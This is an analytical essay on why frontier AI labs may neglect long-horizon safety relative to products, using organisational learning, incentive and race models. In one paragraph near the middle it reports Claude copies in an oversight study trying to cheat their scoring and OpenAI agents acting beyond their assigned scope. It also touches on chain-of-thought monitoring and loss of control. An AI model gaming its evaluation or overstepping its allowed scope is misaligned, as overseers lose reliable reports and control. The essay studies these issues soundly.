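# How AI labs divide attention between shipping products and long-horizon safety problems

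## Product safety, long-horizon safety and what a lab divides between them

Frontier AI labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell access to their models, try to stop those models from harming the people who use them today, and study dangers that more capable models may bring. All of this work uses the same chips, specialists and few executives, so more for one activity usually means less for another. Management researchers have long studied a similar problem in ordinary firms, which must serve their customers today while preparing for what those customers may want in the future.

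Two projects from the spring of 2026 show how different product safety and long-horizon safety work can be. In May, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to better notice when a person moves towards suicide or violence over one long conversation or several separate ones. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after an earlier sign of despair. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about such signs, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time when a serious risk comes up. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in simulated long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI ran these tests itself and published the gains without the underlying rates, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT still fails.

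A month earlier, Anthropic had published *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a study of how people could supervise a model more capable than themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight. A weak model stood in for the human supervisor and taught a stronger model by showing it answers the weak model judged to be good. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could have with perfect teaching. Two human researchers spent seven days on known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then took over the search for better methods and reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The best method gave no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system.

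OpenAI's team can expect to hear fairly soon if its work falls short. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on such a failure. Three weeks later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported that, in further changes, ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI might pause the accounts of people who had several such chats. Nobody outside Anthropic can complain that its oversight method does not work, because nobody yet depends on such a method. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

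### Where the two kinds of safety work part and meet

Product safety is work to prevent problems with models now on sale, such as dangerous advice, misuse or harm to vulnerable users. Long-horizon safety is work on dangers expected from more capable future systems, above all loss of human control. Much of it is alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developers intend and stay open to human correction. Capability research makes models more powerful.

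Whether work counts as product safety or long-horizon safety depends on whether it deals with current or future systems, however severe the possible harm. A filter that stops today's model from helping someone build a biological weapon is therefore product safety. Labs divide the work differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do about them, covers only catastrophic risks. It leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals to governments, counts biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control and the automation of AI research as catastrophic risks, and does not cover child safety or consumer protection. A lab's total for "catastrophic risk" work will therefore mix filters on current products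 with research on future systems, and it will leave out much of what protects users now.

Academic researchers split along a similar line. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from AI ethics, which has concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, with 1,780 from AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate risks. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. That figure is less certain because a language model did the scoring, and it overstates the hostility because a narrow technical paper that never mentions the other field gets the same label as one that deliberately ignores it. Only 59 papers tried to build a serious connection, though both fields worry about transparency and weak governance.

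The techniques a lab uses for product safety and long-horizon safety overlap considerably. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method with future systems in mind. It then became the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant that people would pay for.

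OpenAI also had both long-horizon safety and commercial reasons for hiding the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from customers. A chain of thought is the running text of reasoning that many current models write before they answer. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that if users could see this text, the company would come under pressure to train it to look presentable, and it would stop being good evidence for monitoring what the model was doing. Hiding it also made the model harder for rivals to copy, which Pachocki calls a secondary reason.

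Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, is a third case. Anthropic's framework includes a plan to use it when assessing Claude's behaviour and tendencies, and Pachocki wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal activity. Such a monitor could look for deception in a future research agent or for dangerous requests in customers' chats today.

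Pachocki concludes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. If so, some spending counts towards both safety and capability, and any split of a lab's budget between them will be partly arbitrary. But the claim is convenient for a company that would do the capability work anyway, and it holds best for the nearer problems. Human feedback works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The essay *Alignment is not solved* argues that the hard part of alignment begins when people no longer understand what a model is doing. It reports little progress on difficult tasks without a clear right answer, even though its team devoted much of its 2025 oversight research to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists two common ideas for supervising stronger systems, giving the weaker overseer more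 computing power and having strong systems debate each other, and warns that both may fail for superhuman systems.

### Compute, staff, leaders' time and the power to delay

Compute, the chips and processing time used to train, study and run models, is the easiest of a lab's resources to count. Pachocki treats it as the main driver of progress and says even new algorithms tend to come from people with access to a lot of it. Answering customers' requests uses it too. The Anthropic oversight study shows why safety researchers want a share. A modest budget was enough for an impressive result on two small public models, but the result did not carry over to a commercial one. Anthropic tried only one idea at that scale, so better methods may exist, but finding them would take time on the production system.

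Staff are harder to sort because someone who knows how to train a large model can work on products, capability or safety. Where they work often depends on what managers decide not to pursue. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but has chosen not to because it considers AI that improves AI, and automated alignment research, more urgent. Product safety also relies on people the lab doesn't employ. More than 170 mental health experts helped with an earlier update on emotional distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

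Leaders' time is the scarcest of these resources, since a lab can buy more chips and hire more engineers but has only one chief executive. Pachocki names three priorities for OpenAI. One is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment and keep people involved as AI improves itself. Another is to deliver scientific and economic benefits, and the third is to give everyone a personal AI. He calls the automated researcher and its alignment by far the most urgent. Long-horizon safety is therefore near the top of the list, in the same item as the lab's most ambitious capability project.

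The authority to delay a release cannot be divided into shares, because a person or committee either has it or does not. A lab that uses it loses sales and ground to competitors. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee holds this authority. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions for the company's restructuring, the committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

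### The vocabulary of ambidexterity

In management research, exploitation means improving and selling what an organisation already does well, with no suggestion of abuse. A car maker does this when it makes its petrol engine slightly more efficient each year, and a lab does it when it makes its current chatbot faster and cheaper to run. The results of this work come quickly, and managers can measure them.

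Exploration is the search for new knowledge whose payoff is uncertain and late. The organisation theorist James March made the terms "exploration" and "exploitation" standard with a 1991 model. He also helped to describe learning myopia, the tendency of organisations that learn from feedback to overlook what is distant or rare. OpenAI's work on reasoning models began as exploration. Its first convincing results came in mid-2023, from an internal project called RLSlow. By Pachocki's account, such models were a rapidly growing part of the economy three years later.

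Organisational ambidexterity is the ability to exploit existing products and look for new ones at the same time. A firm that relies on one product for ten years and then stops everything to look for another is not ambidextrous, and it may start looking too late.

One option is structural separation, in which a firm puts exploration in its own unit, with its own staff, goals and budget, and connects that unit to the rest of the firm only through senior management. A lab could do this by giving an alignment team a guaranteed share of compute and a leader who reports to the chief executive. This shields the team from the pressure of upcoming product launches, but it also makes the team depend heavily on a few senior people to defend its budget and share its findings with the rest of the lab.

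In contextual ambidexterity, the same people decide how to divide their time between the two kinds of work, without a separate unit, and managers try to create conditions that help them do this sensibly. In a lab, the researchers who train a new model would also study whether it deceives its developers. They would know the model well, but a deadline would put pressure on both parts of their job at once.

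### Three claimants instead of two

Management researchers devised the terms "exploitation" and "exploration" for firms that divide their attention between the present business and the next one. A frontier lab divides its attention among current products, long-horizon capability research and long-horizon safety. Work on current products, including most of the work that keeps them safe, is exploitation. Capability research is exploration in the ordinary commercial sense, because it gives the lab something better to sell if it succeeds, and a lab that neglects it loses customers to competitors.

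Long-horizon safety is slow and uncertain, like exploration, but most of the losses it prevents would fall on people outside the lab. If a future system escaped human control, the lab's shareholders would bear only a small part of the damage. A share prospectus warns investors of what could cost them money, so it is an odd place to describe such an event. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) jokingly called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" ahead of the Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings.

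Competition makes this worse, because a lab that takes precautions alone bears the whole burden and cannot keep the benefit. Anthropic's earlier framework committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The Anthropic policy in force since July 2026 drops that promise for the most demanding measures, on the grounds that if careful labs paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument has some force, but it also excuses the company from the steps that would burden it most.

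Part of long-horizon safety work has a commercial return. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether a model tries to do the task set for it, from value alignment, whether it holds to good principles in unfamiliar situations. He describes goal alignment as extremely useful in practice, which is plausible, since customers will not pay for an agent that ignores instructions. He also expects progress in general to depend more and more on confidence in monitoring. The comparison with exploration is fair for this part of the work, but it can mislead badly for the rest. A lab could fit the definition of ambidexterity, with a profitable chatbot and a research programme that produces its successor, and still neglect the work on controlling that successor.

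### Young firms, their money and their owners

Much of the management literature is about incumbents, established firms whose position is threatened by a new technology or market. Google is one, with its old and very profitable search business. OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description only partly, because they began with the distant goal and added products later. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Anthropic's 2021 incorporation papers, quoted in Willison (2026), committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Incumbents usually have to learn to look beyond their customers, whereas the danger for labs like these is that customers and investors gradually pull them away from their founding purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its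 mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and finally removed every reference to safety.

The labs make most of their money from subscriptions and from fees that businesses pay to use the models. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss looks worse than it was because, as the company's value rose, an accounting rule forced it to revalue notes that were, in effect, already shares. He puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments equal about twelve years of sales at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing fast to pay for what it has ordered.

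Both companies are now public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the October 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation with 26% of the business, Microsoft with about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors with 47%. The Foundation appoints and can replace every director of the business, and on safety and security questions those directors may consider only the mission. This is a strong safeguard on paper, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the two boards had almost the same members, which leaves the Foundation largely supervising itself.

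The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own. It is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its income from advertising.

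By 2026 these arrangements also had to deal with dangers that many people had recently called speculative. Some of the Claude copies in Anthropic's oversight study tried to cheat on the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents took actions beyond their assigned scope in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki wrote afterwards that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

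## Theory: why organisations neglect distant and unmeasured problems

Leaders of AI labs talk openly about losing control of future systems, so if their companies neglect the problem, ignorance is a poor explanation. Since 1991, organisation theorists and economists have developed several better ones, based on how organisations learn, which problems reach the people in charge, what managers can measure, and who bears the losses when things go wrong. Most of these writers had factories, schools or ordinary companies in mind, so their reasoning may not hold when the neglected problem is harm to people outside the firm.

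### How an organisation stops learning

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) argues that exploitation gives quicker feedback than exploration. The results of exploitation are also easier to trace to their cause, while those of exploration often appear in another part of the organisation. An organisation that does more of whatever has just worked will therefore improve at exploitation sooner. Exploitation then gives even better results, which widens its advantage over exploration. March concluded that this kind of learning tends to work in the short run but to be self-destructive in the long run.

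March then used a computer simulation to show a less obvious way for learning to go wrong. The simulated world contains 30 facts, each set to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Fifty people start with a random belief about each fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The organisation also has an official view, which starts at 0 on every fact. March calls this view its code, and it represents the procedures, norms and rules through which members learn how things are.

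In each round, wherever the code contains a belief that differs from a person's, that person adopts the code's belief with probability p1, the socialisation rate. The code can also change to match the majority belief among people whose beliefs are correct on more facts than the code's. If most of these people disagree with the code about a fact, the code stays as it is with probability (1 − p2)^k, where p2 is the rate at which the code learns and k is the number of them who disagree with it minus the number who agree. With p2 at 0.5 and k at 3, the code changes seven times out of eight.

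Members of an organisation learn from its code of accepted beliefs and also shape that code, so mistakes pass both ways, and nobody checks the beliefs directly against the facts. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, true or false, and those beliefs stop changing.

March ran each setting of his simulation 80 times. When people quickly adopted the organisation's code of shared beliefs, beliefs stopped changing sooner and were less accurate. They were most accurate when people adopted the code slowly and the code changed quickly to match the best-informed among them. The code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it. A newcomer who adopts the code in the first week benefits at once, because it is usually more accurate than the average person. But if the newcomer was right about something and the code was wrong, the correct belief disappears before the code can absorb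 it, whereas a slow learner keeps that belief for longer.

In simulated groups that mixed fast and slow learners, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement but the fast ones gained most from it, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly. Staff turnover could have a similar effect to slow learning. Where people adopted the code quickly, replacing some of them with recruits improved the code because the recruits had different beliefs, even though they knew less on average. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also found that a little turnover helps and reduces the harm from fast socialisation. March added that recruits whose beliefs already resemble the code bring much less benefit.

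Researchers who worry about loss of control may be an AI lab's version of March's slow learners, if they keep their concern after months among colleagues who think mainly about the next launch. But March's simulation assumes that the best-informed people can be found by comparing their beliefs with the right answers. A car maker can eventually do something similar by looking at sales, but a lab can't yet find out which of its researchers is right about a system that nobody has built. Keeping dissenters on staff preserves a correct minority view, but it doesn't help managers recognise that the view is correct.

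### Distant times, distant places and failures

In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) divided learning myopia into three forms: the neglect of distant times, distant places and failures.

Their example of neglecting distant times is Ford, which became so good at making the Model T cheaply that it had to close its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. They also point out that by the time a firm needs a new kind of knowledge, it may be too late to acquire it, and before then nobody can specify exactly what to learn. This problem is acute in long-horizon safety. A manager who asks what a piece of research is for may get only a vague answer, even when the research is worth doing.

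Distant places include other departments, other firms and society at large, and a strategy that is good for one of them can be bad for the rest. Levinthal and March give the example of new ideas, which spread to imitators while the explorer bears the cost and risk of finding them. Each firm would rather copy, but if every firm does so, there are soon no new ideas to copy. Much safety research fits this pattern, since a published method for controlling a model also helps a lab's competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists these spillovers and high upfront costs among the reasons why AI companies invest too little in safety research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours compulsory insurance, but the point about spillovers does not depend on that remedy.

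As an organisation gets better at its work, it has fewer failures to learn from. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety, where major accidents are so rare that careful and careless engineers may see the same results for years, and experience probably makes both groups overconfident. Promotion adds to the effect. Firms promote people whose projects went well, some of whom were lucky, so senior managers have on average had better results than they will get in future. The claim about nuclear engineers is a prediction, since Levinthal and March reached it by reasoning and did not measure confidence.

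Their account also explains how good product safety work could hold back long-horizon safety. When lower-level staff solve a problem, the people above them feel less pressure to change anything. A weapons manufacturer facing cuts in the American military budget may find new customers abroad, which hides the larger problem with its business. Similarly, a team that quickly patches each bad chatbot answer may keep customers satisfied, so management has less reason to ask why the model behaves as it does.

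### Which problems reach decision-makers

A chief executive can know about a danger and still not have it in mind when making important decisions. Ocasio (1997) built a theory of company behaviour on this observation in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*. Decision-makers act on the few issues they are attending to, and their situation determines which issues those are. The firm creates that situation through its channels, meaning its meetings, reports, budget procedures and other settings where people take decisions.

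Ocasio drew on field experiments about litter to show how much the situation matters. Robert Cialdini and his collaborators found that people dropped less litter when they saw a single piece on the ground than when the place was spotless. The single piece probably reminded them of a value they already held, that littering is wrong.

A firm may address long-term threats in its strategic plan while basing its investment decisions on short-term cash flow. An AI lab's leaders could rank loss of control first in an annual plan and, a week later, approve a compute budget in which alignment research appears only as a cost. They could do this without hypocrisy, because the budget meeting has its own documents, deadline and participants, and loss of control may not come up.

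Formal procedures therefore matter beyond what they literally require. A committee that must approve a launch, or a rule that requires tests for dangerous abilities beforehand, puts a distant danger on the agenda on a definite date. The effect depends on factors such as who attends and how much time remains before the announcement. If the committee meets after the marketing department has booked the launch event, its members will mostly think about the event rather than the danger.

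Ocasio called his theory preliminary. Its breadth is a weakness, because an observer can explain any decision after the fact by where managers' attention was. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph et al., 2024) describes the theory as influential in strategy research, but that does not mean it has been confirmed. The theory is most useful when someone can identify the channels in advance and check which issues pass through them.

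### Paying for what managers can measure

How employees are paid also affects where they direct their attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee who divides effort among several tasks while the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. In the simplest version the wage is w = αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is the fixed salary. A bonus encourages effort, but the employer has to compensate the employee for the risk of bad luck in the measurement. With one measure, the total gain to both sides is B − C − ½rα²σ², where B is the benefit of the work, C is its personal cost to the employee, r is the employee's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The employer chooses the α that maximises this total, knowing that the employee will respond with the effort that leaves them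 best off.

If an employee has two equally tiring tasks and the employer can measure only one, any bonus on the measured task will lead the employee to spend all their working time on it, because moving an hour from the other task brings extra pay for no extra effort. With a fixed salary, the employee has no financial reason to prefer either task and can divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract may therefore be a fixed salary, even when one task is easy to measure and people respond strongly to bonuses.

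Their examples include production workers who neglect their machines when paid by output, and teachers who may give up encouraging curiosity to drill basic skills when their pay depends on test scores. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

A lab can count users, revenue and benchmark scores every week, but not disasters that did not happen. Counting alignment papers is a poor substitute, since a team could publish many without making any future system safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong bonuses only for the first. This is another reason for structural separation, since a safety team needs different rewards as well as protection from launches.

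Putting measured and unmeasured work in separate jobs might achieve less in a frontier lab than in a factory. Employees own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and share value is a measured result that depends heavily on products. A safety researcher with a fixed salary and a large shareholding still gains from a successful product launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the employer wants both tasks done. An employer who cares less about safety than the public does can separate the jobs and hire very few people for safety.

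### Why prevention earns no credit

The title of Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, states the complaint behind more than a dozen case studies in industries from cars to chemicals. Repenning and Sterman wanted to know why firms abandon improvement programmes that work. In their account, output depends on the time people spend working and on capability, which is how much each hour produces. Capability rises, after a delay, when people spend time on maintenance and improvement. Without that effort it wears away. The trouble develops like this:

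1. Output falls short of the target, and managers press people to do more.
2. People work longer hours, which raises output for as long as they can keep it up.
3. When there are no spare hours left, they take time from maintenance and improvement. Output rises again, because capability has not yet begun to fall.
4. Some months or years later capability does fall. Each hour now produces less, and the shortfall returns.
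5. Managers press harder, and people take still more time from maintenance.

The loop can also be helpful, since better equipment leaves people more time to improve it further, but it was harmful in most of the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied.

Much of the damage comes from the delay between neglecting a problem and seeing the consequences. Supervisors who skip maintenance enjoy what Repenning and Sterman (2002) call a "grace period" of higher output and lower costs, which looks like proof that the maintenance was unnecessary. This period can last a few months for simple machinery and several years for something as complex as product development. Rescuing a late order is also more visible than preventing a breakdown. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors*, Repenning and Sterman studied one firm's attempt to improve two of its main processes and found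 that success depended on this delay and on what managers blamed for poor performance.

*The Capability Trap* extends the argument to cases where the victims are outside the organisation, including abused children and the people killed when the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis collapsed. These cases suggest that a theory about factories can apply to safety, but a few examples chosen because they fit can't show how common the pattern is.

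### An illustration: two quiet years

An invented example shows how these effects can combine. Suppose a serious danger has a 1% chance each month of giving a visible warning sign, and a manager cuts the remaining safety budget by 3% after every month without one. The chance of seeing no sign in 24 months is 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 79%, and 24 such cuts would leave 48% of the original budget. So in about four cases out of five, the manager would cut the budget by roughly half without seeing any sign of a danger that was present throughout.

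No single cut looks reckless, and a quiet month is some evidence of safety, but the manager gives it far too much weight. The manager might have started out thinking it equally likely that the danger was real, with a 1% chance of a sign each month, or that there was no danger and would never be a sign. In that case, two quiet years should lower the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 44%. If the budget should follow that probability, a cut of about 12% would be reasonable, but the manager has cut more than four times as much.

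### Who bears the loss

A rational manager would avoid that mistake but might still spend too little, because the firm does not bear most of the loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion and that a piece of safety work would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The work is worth $10 billion to society (0.1% of $10 trillion). If the firm is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so the work is worth at most $1 billion to them. If the work costs $3 billion, it is worth doing for society but not for the shareholders.

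The gap depends on how large the total loss is relative to the firm's value. When an ordinary company misses a new technology, most of the loss falls on its shareholders, so they have good reason to worry about it. The gap would be wider than in the example for a smaller lab valued at $100 billion, because the work would be worth at most $100 million to its owners.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the damage it might cause. Trout identifies this as one of the main reasons the threat of lawsuits gives too little protection against AI catastrophes. The problem can arise without bad faith, because company law deliberately limits what shareholders can lose. For most businesses, that limit is far above any harm they are likely to do.

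### What competition adds

A lab that wanted to close the gap would still have to worry about its rivals. The best-known model of this problem comes from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Several teams race to build an AI system that will transform the world. Each has a capability c, its speed with no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and every loser receives 1 − e, where e measures how bad it is to lose. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds losing as bad as disaster.

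Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower will hold back only if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

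If the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity between the teams (e) is 1, the highest safety level the leader can safely choose is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.25, the safety level can rise to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. Two equally matched teams take no precautions unless e is zero, although both would prefer a careful race with an even chance of winning. A windfall clause, an advance promise to share extraordinary profits, would help by making it less bad to lose.

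Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each decide how much of their compute to spend on capability research. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. When the labs race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same transition takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

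Gan also finds that when one lab alone slows to the speed of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the danger falls much less than it would if the rule bound every lab. Adding more labs makes each of them race harder. Even the common rule serves only the labs, since it ignores losses to everyone else, so AI companies that all followed it perfectly would still have the incentive gap.

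There is some evidence that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple game. Those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's previous move. Attitude to risk did not explain these choices by itself. Unlike company leaders, the players had no boards, regulators or staff to answer to, so the experiment supports the reasoning about followers but does not show how far real labs would go.

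March's 1991 article examined which organisations are most likely to come first in a competition when their results vary around an average. With one rival, only the average matters, but variability matters more as the number of rivals grows, because only an exceptional result will win. Weaker competitors then take bigger risks, and stronger ones have to do the same. March welcomed this because it keeps organisations exploring. In AI, it favours risky bets on capability. Precautions mostly prevent very bad results, which helps a firm avoid coming last but does little to help it come first.

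### Which explanations carry over to preventing harm

Some of this reasoning, including the usual remedies for neglected exploration, applies only if the neglected activity would eventually make money. Patents work because the explorer can sell the invention, and ambitious targets work because a firm notices when it misses them. Neither gives a lab much reason to prevent a loss that would fall on people outside it. March's race for first place also depends on a prize, which labs win through capability rather than safety.

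Levinthal and March also describe how new firms replace an established firm that fails to adapt, which may leave the economy as a whole better off. This correction works because the failing firm bears the loss from its own mistake and its customers can go elsewhere. If a lab lost control of a dangerous system, the correction would not prevent a catastrophe, because a more careful lab could replace the first only after the harm was done.

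The loop that Repenning and Sterman describe applies partly to AI labs. Skipping maintenance eventually damages a factory's output, which hurts the firm and can force it to change. Neglecting product safety may have a similar effect, as complaints and emergency repairs take up more and more staff time. Neglecting long-horizon safety need not slow the lab at all. Its models could keep improving and selling while the ability to control the next generation falls further behind, so the lab would not get the warning that a factory manager gets from falling output.

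The other mechanisms operate whether or not preventing a danger would make money. Either way, the danger can go undiscussed in budget meetings. Bonuses draw effort away from any task that managers can't measure, and the rarity of warnings misleads staff in a nuclear plant just as it does in a car company. The incentive gap and the race over precautions apply specifically to harm that spreads beyond the firm. Theory therefore gives more reason to expect neglect of long-horizon safety than of long-term commercial research, because the familiar causes of neglect still apply to safety but several of the usual corrections don't.

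### What might offset the gap

Companies have their own reasons to avoid disaster, including some that don't appear on a balance sheet, most obviously reputation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes reputation in a model where two teams share a market in proportion to their speed. If customers discover that a team has ignored precautions, that team earns nothing. A team that doubles its speed by ignoring precautions would take two thirds of the market against a careful rival, instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions and the risk of disaster, this raises its expected earnings only if the chance of discovery is below one in four.

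Reputation can strongly discipline labs when customers can see the problem, as they often can when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Its effect is much weaker for a flaw that nobody can detect until a more capable model exists. A disaster would also damage the whole industry. Trout compares the possible effect to that of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident. This shared risk gives labs a common interest in industry standards, but it also tempts each lab to leave the work to the others.

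Liability has similar limits. Trout argues that markets and lawsuits together give firms a fair incentive to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers, but much less incentive to prevent catastrophes that hurt everyone else. Even if a court took everything the company owned, that would cover only a tenth of the loss in the $10 trillion example. The worst catastrophes might also leave no survivors to sue or no working court to hear the case.

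Recruitment may do more, because it turns a distant danger into an immediate problem. If skilled researchers refuse to work for a careless lab, its managers feel the loss this year. The threat is strongest while such researchers are scarce and have other offers. But if they do leave, the lab can become worse. Levinthal and March borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's point that when an organisation's most demanding members leave, those who remain demand less of it. By March's reasoning, new recruits could make up for this only if the lab did not choose them for agreeing with it.

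In Ocasio's theory, a chief executive's personal values matter to the extent that the position leaves room to act on them, and founders with voting control have more room than most managers. They can spend $3 billion on work that is worth $1 billion to shareholders. This freedom is the best answer to the incentive gap because it doesn't rely on safety being profitable, but it does rely on the founders' judgment. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions in a young industry full of start-ups, and founders who have already succeeded against the odds are likely to expect to do so again.

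Sincere conviction can also lead a lab to take fewer precautions. A founder who believes that rivals are reckless will think it very bad to lose to them. In the race model, this is a high value of e, which leads the leader to choose a lower level of safety. Anthropic's reason for weakening its framework was a version of this argument, and the company may be more careful than its rivals. But every lab in a race can believe this about itself, and the more strongly they all believe it, the fewer precautions each will take.

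## Statistical studies of firms that pursue short-term and long-term work at once

The theories of learning, attention and pay all predict that firms will drift towards work that brings quick results, but not how much this harms them or what kind of organisation can resist it. Management researchers have tried to answer both questions, mostly by surveying executives and comparing their answers with how well their companies did.

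### Whether doing both pays

*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (He and Wong, 2004) compared the innovation strategies of 206 manufacturing firms with their sales growth. Firms that combined exploration with exploitation grew faster, while those that relied heavily on one grew more slowly. The growth could be the cause rather than the result, because a company with rising sales can more easily afford to do both.

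In *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009) measured exploration and exploitation from news coverage rather than from executives' descriptions of their own firms. They followed 279 manufacturing and information technology companies from the 1989 S&P 500 index through 2004. A computer program searched 258,513 Reuters news items about these companies for the words March had used to define the two terms, such as "search", "risk" and "discovery" for exploration and "production" and "efficiency" for exploitation. A firm's score for a year was the exploration words as a share of all the matches.

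Counting words is a crude way to measure exploration. The researchers removed false matches such as "PlayStation" and "Internet Explorer", but a story about the risk of a lawsuit might still have counted as exploration. As a check, they had people classify the business actions of 14 companies by hand. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the scores from word counts, where 1 would be a perfect match.

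The study measured performance by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. Investors pay for future profits as well as present ones, so Q should reflect benefits that do not yet appear in the accounts. In an industry with average research spending, the estimated effect of an exploration score x on Q was 0.321x − 0.221x². The curve peaks at x = 0.321 ÷ (2 × 0.221), or about 0.73, where Q is 0.12 higher than for a firm with no exploratory words. For a company with $10 billion of assets, that difference is $1.2 billion of market value.

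About 80% of the companies explored less than the best amount. The evidence that a firm can explore too much is weaker. At x = 1, where all the counted words are exploratory, Q is still 0.10 higher than at x = 0, and the squared term that bends the curve downwards is statistically significant only at the 10% level. If the curve did not bend, even more firms would have been exploring too little. The score measures words in news stories, so 0.73 does not show how a firm should split its budget.

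The effect also varied by industry, from large where firms spent heavily on research to close to zero where they spent little. Frontier labs spend heavily on research, so the finding for research-heavy industries is the most relevant to them.

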